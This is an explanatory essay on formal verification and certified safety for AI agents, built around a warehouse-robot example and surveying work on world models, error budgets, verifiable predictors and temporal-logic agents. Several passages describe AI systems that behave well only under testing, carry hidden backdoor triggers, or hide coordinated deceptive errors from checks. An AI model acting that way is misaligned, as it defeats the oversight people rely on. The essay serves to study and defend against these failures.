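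The labels are easier to test, although the experiments on latent models provide no evidence about them. This is because the label in a simulated task is computed from the simulator's state, so it is correct by definition. A safety inspector could drive the real robot into a padded post and count how often the bumper switch closes. If it closes in all 59 staged collisions, its miss rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The inspector would have to repeat the test for side impacts, which the switch in the earlier example mostly missed.

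Evidence about model error comes from the robot's own logs, ideally from trips the developer did not use for training. An independent evaluator could measure the error. The results so far are discouraging, since the smallest transition loss in Delgrange's five control tasks was 0.131, while the error budget below allows about 0.0005.

The soundness of the verifier has the best support. A model checker can output its risk value for each state, and a much smaller second program can confirm these values with one update. But small checkers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean, a proof checker mathematicians use, accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since released a patch. It doesn't affect PRISM, but it is a good reason to check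 an important result with two independently written programs.

The fifth condition fails if the robot drives with its original neural policy instead of the distilled one, or if someone installs an update after the check. Ammann points out that a regulator or customer who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. The manufacturer could put a cryptographic fingerprint of the encoder, policy and decoder into the certificate, and design the robot not to start if its components don't match the fingerprint. This looks like the easiest condition to meet, at least for a robot that doesn't learn while in use. A robot that keeps learning needs a new certificate after every update.

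Monitoring provides evidence of a change only after the change has begun. The warehouse operator often knows earlier, because somebody schedules the forklifts and orders the shelves. A rule requiring the affected certificates to be suspended for every such change would take little effort and might catch more changes than a statistical alarm.

The failure probabilities of the six conditions can also add up. If each condition fails with probability 0.05, the chance that all six hold could be as low as 0.70. A verified probability of 0.98 then supports an overall probability of only 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.69. An overall probability of 0.95 would require each condition to fail with probability at most about 0.005. Nobody knows how to establish such a figure for "the formula expresses what people want", so an accurate certificate would list that condition as an assumption without giving it a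 probability.

### An error budget for the corridor

The allowance for model error can be calculated. At a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor's checked value is 0.802. Suppose the designer requires at least 0.75, which leaves 0.052 for errors. If the reward loss is zero, the abstraction bound multiplies the transition loss by 99:

| Transition loss | Allowance | Value left | Requirement of 0.75 |
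|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.792 | met |
| 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.752 | just met |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.703 | not met |
| 0.131 | 13 | none | not met |

A model passes if it misplaces 0.01% of the probability at each step and fails if it misplaces 0.1%.

Even the first row is weaker than it looks. The bound applies to the average error over the states the robot visits, but the checked value of 0.802 is for the start of the trip, where the error could be twenty times as large. With a loss of 0.0001, the allowance then becomes 0.198, and subtracting it from 0.802 leaves 0.604.

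The loss is also an estimate, and its estimation error counts toward the same limit. If the measured loss is 0.0001, the average bound allows an estimation error of about 0.0004. Reaching that precision takes about 19 million steps by Delgrange and colleagues' formula, or more than 900,000 trips through the corridor.

A worse problem is that the shortcut, which crashes on 15 per cent of trips, also satisfies "at least 0.75", even with a perfect model, because its true value at this discount is 0.769. To exclude it, the designer has to raise the requirement to 0.77, which cuts the permitted loss to about 0.0003. A threshold on a discounted value is hard to interpret, and here a plausible choice would certify the wrong route even if conditions two to six all held.

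### Guaranteed Safe AI and the case against relying on tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* generalises this kind of claim from a robot's route to AI systems as a whole. Its seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, define a guaranteed safe system by three criteria:

- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.
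- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible overstates the dangers.

The definition allows weaker and stronger versions of each component. A system can use one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same is true of specifications. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification on every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and an even weaker one is an estimate of that bound that becomes correct as computing power grows.

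Delgrange's latent model is a single world model, while an interval MDP represents a set of models by giving ranges of probabilities. If the errors stayed within budget, the robot would have the second kind of guarantee. With the transition losses that Delgrange and colleagues have published, it would have none of the three kinds. The criterion about future effects is even harder to meet, because the model must include events such as a worker stepping into the aisle or a parcel falling off a shelf.

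*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives several reasons to build such a system rather than rely on thorough testing. Testers can miss failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Finally, tests support conclusions only about conditions like those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention and human drivers then start to drive more aggressively around it, the record is no longer good evidence that the car is safe.

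The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

The car example, if anything, overstates what testing can show. The paper infers from a million clean miles that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million. The calculation used for the robot's clean trips gives only 63 per cent confidence in that inference, and 95 per cent confidence would require about three million clean miles.

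The same arithmetic applies to a learned world model, because the robot also has to estimate the model's probabilities and losses from trips. If drivers become more aggressive, the model goes out of date along with the test record. The model-based approach has its clearest advantage against a policy that behaves differently when someone is watching. A model checker examines every latent state, whether or not a test ever reached it, and a latent policy can't react to anything that the latent state leaves out. The policy therefore can't hide a trigger from the checker unless the encoder has learned to pass the trigger on in a bit that the world model predicts badly.

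### Can anyone formalise harm, or model the physical world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the guarantees claimed for the whole approach are too strong. Formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of symbolic rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like that. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to obtain a model and initial data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

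Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main point is that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. He also thinks that the rules exist, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has formal models based on experiments. He expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make such proofs easy to produce. The software proofs below show that he was right on that last point.

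Commenters then argued at length about whether physicists could in principle derive the freezing point of water from the fundamental laws. One thought they could, given enough computing power. Another replied that real models depend on approximations that fit one application and on measurements made at the higher level, so somebody who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice would not know how water freezes under pressure.

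This argument hardly matters for the warehouse. The robot gets hit because it lacks information about where a forklift is and what its driver is about to do, and better physics wouldn't provide that information. Dickson's point about initial conditions is therefore the stronger half of the critique.

A partial answer is that a safety proof doesn't need an exact model if it can use a pessimistic one. Suppose no forklift can exceed 3 metres per second and the robot needs one second to stop. The robot is then safe from moving into a forklift's path if it drives only while every possible forklift is more than 3 metres away, plus its own stopping distance. This requires no prediction of what drivers will do. But the less information the model contains, the more often the robot has to stand still to be safe. It has to assume there is a forklift behind every blind corner, so it can't pass the one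 on the shortcut until somebody installs a camera there.

Formalising harm looks harder than modelling forklifts. Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted that one can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter contrasted this with proving that the program never sends an innocent-looking sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. That proof would require writing down every way in which the rest of the world can break. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA poses no indirect threat to human biology is the same problem in a setting that is much less well understood.

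Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that any specification of something as ambiguous as harm must be incomplete. It also reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. The second result seems less damaging, since NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and people routinely solve NP-complete problems of useful size.

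*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. It suggests defining them for particular contexts or using several specifications at once. For a robot, a list of rules such as "no contact with a person, and no faster than walking pace within two metres of one" would cover most of what matters. Nobody has proposed a list that comes close to doing this for an assistant that talks to millions of people. If the assistant must avoid harm under every plausible definition, it will probably do very little.

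Omohundro said that his own aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, not to prove that a mind always behaves well. An untrusted AI could propose designs or control actions along with proofs, and a simple trusted program would check the proofs before anyone used the designs or actions. A sceptic called this a useful but partial supplement to alignment, because a hostile system could build its own infrastructure in secret. Omohundro agreed that this danger is potentially huge, so the two sides are not so far apart. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, liking formal verification but complaining that many papers about it substantially over-claim.

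### ARIA's change of course

The British funder ARIA has since moved in the same direction. Its original programme thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use that demonstration to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", verified systems that check the AI's proposals before they take effect.

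In the second version of the thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, that consensus is no longer a near-term goal, because timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Frontier AI had also progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the programme cancelled its plan to fine-tune its own machine-learning models and moved the £18 million set aside for this into tools for modelling and verification. Presumably general-purpose models had become good enough at writing proofs that specialised ones were no longer worth the money.

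The first planned application is cybersecurity, followed by energy grids, transport, medical devices and robots that work among people as the tools mature. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. A warehouse robot with a shield and a fallback policy has this structure.

The change is weak evidence about the technical question, because it came from ARIA's revised view of international politics and the speed of AI progress, not from building a gatekeeper that failed. Still, the order of the applications suggests where ARIA expects results soonest, and Ammann says it is an open question how far and how fast verification can spread from software to other kinds of engineering. The programme ends in late 2027, so it may not get to robots.

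Ammann also leaves open how far people can rely on the AI systems that do the work. As proofs get longer and easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read. An AI that also drafts these has much influence over what the proof means.

### How much easier it is when the object is code

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic produced the proofs with the company Theorem. Formal verification on this scale used to take experts years. This work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

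Fuzz tests run a library on random inputs to check for crashes, so each one implicitly specifies that no input should cause a crash. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into formal statements. Anthropic's model Claude then used the Rocq proof checker to prove that the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input below 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes.

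Nearly every condition that is hard to meet for the robot is easy to meet here. Programmers had already written the specification, as tests for their own use. A crash is an exact event in the machine's memory, so no sensor can mislabel it. The processor's manual states what each instruction does, so the model of the environment can be looked up instead of learned from 59 careful trips. The code also stays the same unless somebody edits it.

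EconoTimes notes that the proofs cover only the chosen entry points, in a model with a single thread, a fixed memory budget and a simplified Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a library that unpacks a file into the wrong data without crashing still satisfies its specification. Claude could not prove every target, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved ones.

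The choice of processor affects the fifth condition, that the checked program is the one that runs. Most servers have x86 processors, so they execute a different binary from the one in the proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) closes part of that gap with a proof covering the complete run of one x86 program under Linux. Leip notes that the x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V but far more common.

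*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves more than the absence of crashes. It verifies the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol in unmodified machine code for ARM processors. The proofs establish, among other things, that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checks. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, which have to be right for the proofs to mean what they should. Those lines are far less to read than the proofs, which are 250 times as long, but it is still easy to miss an error in 26,000 lines.

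Even for software, it is hard to get an accurate formal model when a language model writes it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, report a test in which Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. It produced roughly the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading language models, such descriptions almost always had valid syntax but scored only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code. A program that describes a blocked corridor can't be checked against source code in this way, only against the robot's log.

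Proofs of this kind could still show that the robot's shield program blocks every action above its risk limit, and that no input from the laser scanner can crash it. This would strengthen the fourth and fifth conditions, but it would not affect whether the risk figures in the shield's table are true.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also base a safety claim on a world model, but they want to train a system that only predicts, called the Scientist AI Predictor, rather than train an agent and then verify its policy. They aim to argue from the way they train the predictor that it is unlikely to be dangerous.

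The first step is to rewrite the training data so that a web page claiming X becomes the statement "this source claimed X on this date", which is true whether or not X is. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as plain facts. The Predictor then learns to estimate the Bayesian posterior of factual statements, including unobserved ones such as "X is true". This is the probability that follows from a prior belief and all the data. The Predictor should therefore explain human expressions of greed or fear rather than imitate them.

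The second step is to keep the consequences of predictions out of the training. Nobody rewards the Predictor, or selects one version over another, because of what happened after someone used its answers. It can predict what an action would cause, but it is disinterested in the sense that it gains nothing from one outcome rather than another.

When somebody uses the Predictor, a guardrail compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. It blocks the action if acting raises the log-odds by more than a set limit. Suppose the robot has a 0.1 per cent risk of a collision if it stays where it is. Taking the corridor, with a 2 per cent risk, raises the log-odds by 3.0, and taking the shortcut, with a 15 per cent risk, raises them by 5.2. A limit of 4 permits the corridor and blocks the shortcut.

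The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan needs many coordinated mistakes. If a tenth of the Predictors in a band understate the risk on any one critical question, a harmful plan needs twelve such errors, and the errors are independent, then R is one in a trillion. They argue that C is modest because training contains no signal that favours harmful plans. Even if C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be one in a billion.

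Those numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either factor. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a Predictor that has failed to learn that forklifts can reverse will understate the risk on all twelve questions for the same reason. The share of such Predictors may be closer to a tenth than to a trillionth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that an optimiser might arise inside the network and steer the critical answers while its explanations remain coherent. They reply that it would have to show in the explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare under the theorem.

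The safety claim also concerns risk under the posterior, which may differ from the true risk. Take the robot's four clean trips through the shortcut. If the prior treats all collision rates as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/6 for a collision on the next trip, and the guardrail blocks the route. If the prior instead expects a rate of 1 per cent, with the weight of 100 earlier trips, the same rule gives 1/104, and the guardrail lets the robot through.

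The theorem also does not cover an ordinary crash, because it applies to harms that need many coordinated errors, and a collision in the shortcut requires only one error. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, malicious prompts, honest mistakes caused by missing data, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it.

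Delgrange's certificate protects against accidents that somebody has defined in a formula, while the honest predictor protects against a system that deceives the people who rely on it. The predictor also needs no formal definition of harm, because people can ask it in ordinary language whether somebody will get hurt. But its answer is a neural network's estimate, which no model checker has confirmed.

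Combining them would require some changes to Delgrange's learner. DeepSPI, for instance, subtracts the model's errors from the estimated benefit of each action, so training favors policies that go where the model predicts well. This is mostly good for a robot, because it keeps the robot in familiar aisles. But it also means the system improves its predictions by changing what happens, which Bengio and colleagues want to rule out for the Predictor. Developers could keep the robot's risk predictor separate from its policy by training the predictor only on stored logs, between shifts, and never selecting a version of it based on how many parcels the robot delivered.

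## What it would and would not guarantee about capability

A robot can keep to its safety rules and still be bad at its job. In 1,000 steps, the warehouse robot makes 50 trips through the corridor, which on average result in 49 deliveries and one collision. If it takes the shortcut instead, it averages 85 deliveries and 15 collisions in the same time. Requiring a satisfaction probability of 0.95 rules out the shortcut and so reduces deliveries by about 42 per cent. Most managers would accept that reduction, but the certificate doesn't include it because the formula has no term for deliveries per hour.

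The formal reward, the model checker and the error bounds all support the claim that the robot meets its specification, under the six conditions in the last section. Safe policy improvement supports a separate claim, that an update does not make the robot worse. None of these methods shows that the robot is competent at tasks it has never seen. Delgrange expects agents to "acquire new competencies without retraining" by reasoning over the verified parts of their world model, but no experiment on the whole system supports this.

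Composing verified room policies comes closest to fulfilling the hope, since it can certify a new route made of stretches the robot already drives. But if the manager asks for a parcel from a high shelf and the robot has no policy for lifting, combining its existing policies won't produce one.

The claim about updates also does not guarantee any improvement, since a system that rejects every update satisfies it. If the system tolerates a small loss at each update, the losses can add up unless it compares every new policy with the original one. With a tolerance of 0.005, 26 updates could take the robot from the corridor's 0.98 to the shortcut's 0.85. *Deep SPI*'s better Atari scores came from settings that its theorem does not cover, so they support the training method but not the guarantee.

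### Completing a task and satisfying a formula

Robotics benchmarks typically count an attempt as successful as soon as the goal holds at one moment. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool that evaluates robots against signal temporal logic, reran 47 successful attempts at a task with two mugs and let the robot's policy act for one more second. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one run, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. The delivery formula has the same weakness, since a robot can satisfy it by resting a package on the bench just long enough to register "delivered", then drive off with the package.

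Training a robot to satisfy a formal specification can also make it worse at its ordinary task. *Logic-VLA* (2026), a robot-control model that takes an English instruction and a formula, therefore has separate scores for satisfying the formula and completing the instruction. Evaluations of similar systems should probably report both, because a robot that stays parked scores perfectly on "never collide" without completing its task.

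### When the sound answer is to refuse

A requirement may go unproven because no available policy meets it, or because the data are insufficient to prove that one does. A checker that works with ranges of probabilities can distinguish these cases by computing the satisfaction probability twice, once with the least favourable values in each range and once with the most favourable. The table shows this for a requirement of 0.95, with 95 per cent confidence in each bound.

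| Data | Worst case | Best case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 20 collisions in 1,000 trips | 0.97 | 0.99 | certified |
| Shortcut, no collisions in 4 trips | 0.47 | 1.00 | undecided |
| Shortcut, 15 collisions in 100 trips | 0.78 | 0.91 | ruled out |

The robot should refuse the shortcut in both cases. More data could still change the answer after four trips, but almost certainly won't after 100 trips with 15 collisions, and the manager then has to change the route, the requirement or the warehouse. If the data rule out every route, the robot should refuse the delivery and report why.

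A sound system will also refuse some good routes. Suppose the designer fixes a test of 234 trips for the corridor, whose true collision rate is 0.02. To certify a rate below 0.05, the test can allow up to six collisions, and the corridor passes about four times in five. The rest of the time, the robot refuses a route that comfortably meets the requirement. The problem is much worse with latent models. In the five control tasks of Delgrange and colleagues, every error bound was too loose to certify anything. A robot that needed a certificate to act would have refused all five tasks, although the distilled policies did about as well as the originals.

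### Following instructions that were not in the training

The best evidence for competence at new tasks comes from agents that follow unfamiliar temporal-logic formulas without retraining. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train an agent on short random lists of stages, such as "reach b while avoiding a, then reach d while avoiding c". The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the list and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The lists get longer as the agent improves, up to three stages in one environment, a grid with twelve letters at random positions.

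When given a new formula, a program translates it into a Büchi automaton and lists the paths that lead to an accepting cycle. Each path becomes a sequence of stages. The agent follows the sequence with the highest value under its learned value function, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

On 16 unfamiliar formulas in three simulated environments, the agent succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of runs. In the letter grid, it reached twelve targets in order 98 per cent of the time, and did equally well on a formula whose automaton has 656 states. But it succeeded only 82 per cent of the time on a short formula that required it to avoid five letters at once. Success also generally fell as the number of basic facts rose from 8 to 20. For some formulas, the automaton is too large to build.

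Jackermeier and Abate discount every time step to encourage efficient behaviour, accepting that this may lower the probability of success. They used a discount factor of 0.94 in the letter grid. With that factor and the same rewards, the delivery robot would take the shortcut.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent, GenZ-LTL, on single stages and treats everything it must avoid as a hard constraint. The method also merges the sensor readings for all forbidden places into one signal, which works only if the sensors report each kind of place separately. If GenZ-LTL cannot complete a stage in time, it tries another way of satisfying the formula. In one test, the formula offered a choice between a magenta zone and a spot that was both blue and green, but the blue and green zones did not overlap. GenZ-LTL abandoned the impossible option and could switch to magenta,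 while the older methods got stuck. GenZ-LTL returns failure when no option remains, but this does not prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, because an earlier choice may have ruled out a solution.

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods. The table gives their results for a simulated robot that drives between coloured zones. The last column covers endless tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two zones while avoiding two others.

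| Method | Success, formulas like those in training | Success, unfamiliar formulas | Violations, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | – |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | – |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 4% |

GenZ-LTL is clearly the most reliable here, but even a 4 per cent violation rate is a problem for an endless task, because violations accumulate for as long as the robot runs. None of these agents can follow an instruction about a basic fact absent from training, such as "wet floor", which Guo and colleagues list as an open problem.

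The figures also depend on who measures them. On one letter-grid formula, DeepLTL succeeded 97 per cent of the time in its developers' tests and 81 per cent of the time in tests by GenZ-LTL's developers. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) rebuilt six methods in one framework to make comparisons fairer. It found that methods that consider the whole task perform worse as the number of basic facts grows. The methods that scale better depend on simplifications specific to one environment and don't plan several stages ahead.

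*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) tests a robot-arm model on 128 unfamiliar formulas with timed goals, and counts a success if any of 256 candidate motions satisfies the formula. The model succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A simpler version scored 48 per cent when given formulas and 37 per cent when given English, so the formal language seems to help. A real arm carries out only one motion, so it would need a checker to predict which of the 256 will work.

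### What caution costs

Shields and filters reduce performance mainly when they lack information. In the gravity-well task of Brorholt and colleagues, an agent whose shield had to learn the probabilities earned less than half as much as one whose shield was given them. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, only the filters that were bad at detecting the block reduced the number of goals reached.

An agent that can see what to avoid can obey a strict rule with little loss of capability. On four fairly short zone formulas, GenZ-LTL's successful runs took 16 per cent more steps than DeepLTL's, but it succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for DeepLTL. On four longer formulas, Guo and colleagues found GenZ-LTL both faster and more reliable than DeepLTL. GenZ-LTL learns its constraints and has no proof that it will obey them, so these figures do not include any loss of performance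 from certification.

In the warehouse, performance would suffer most if a strict shield kept blocking a safe shortcut for lack of data. This would halve the number of deliveries.

### Whether competence requires a world model

Delgrange's hope of reuse would be more plausible if every competent agent needed a world model anyway. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent observes the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal that chains together up to n subgoals, including goals that offer alternatives, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

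Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then calculate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a series of choices. In the warehouse example, the robot will drive the same stretch n times and must first choose whether to aim for at most k collisions or more than k. A competent robot chooses the more likely target. The value of k at which its choice switches reveals the collision rate, although the robot never states a probability.

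The table gives the largest possible error for an agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success (δ = 0.1).

| True probability | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.016 (collision per step, shortcut) | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 0.001 (collision per step, corridor) | 0.016 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |

At n = 100, the permitted error for the shortcut is larger than the collision risk, so the theorem allows a highly competent robot whose implicit model predicts no collisions there. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but a safety certificate depends on those transitions. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

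In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered accurate probabilities on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents and to agents that cannot observe everything.

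In a small environment, the recovered probabilities and their error bounds would form an interval MDP, which a model checker can read. Richens and colleagues suggest using the method to find faults in the behaviour of agents that follow temporal-logic instructions. But a verifier can't simply read the world model out of a capable neural network. The method has to query the policy about every transition, and a latent space of 16,384 states allows 268 million transitions for each action. The error bound also requires δ, and calculating δ requires knowing the best possible success rate, which normally takes a model of the environment.

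Another limit is that the theorem shows that broad competence implies a model, whereas Delgrange hopes a verified model will produce competence. A verified model can do that only if it covers the new task and a planner can search it.

### The distance to frontier models

The agents that follow temporal-logic formulas are tiny by current standards. DeepLTL's policy uses a network with three layers of 64 units, and Jackermeier and colleagues can train ten copies on consumer hardware in about eight minutes. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields on at most 2,000 states. General-purpose models have nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and written proofs about 123 software libraries, without certified world models or measured abstraction errors. Their training does include automatic checks, such as the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that Delgrange cites, but checking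 one answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. So far, Delgrange's design is a way to make modest agents more trustworthy, and there is no evidence that it makes agents more capable.

Frontier models may narrow the gap. If they can write proofs in weeks that used to take experts years, they can also draft PRISM programs and barrier functions, and search for latent models small enough to check. Experiments are also getting faster. Jaxolotl cut the time for ten training runs of GenZ-LTL from 13.4 hours to 3.7 minutes. This argument is strong for software, where the rules are already written down, but weaker for the warehouse, where most of the effort goes into collecting data. A better prover does not reduce the 59 clean trips needed to certify an aisle. A capable model might, however, propose a barrier that keeps forklifts out of the shortcut, which would leave a much simpler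 environment to verify.
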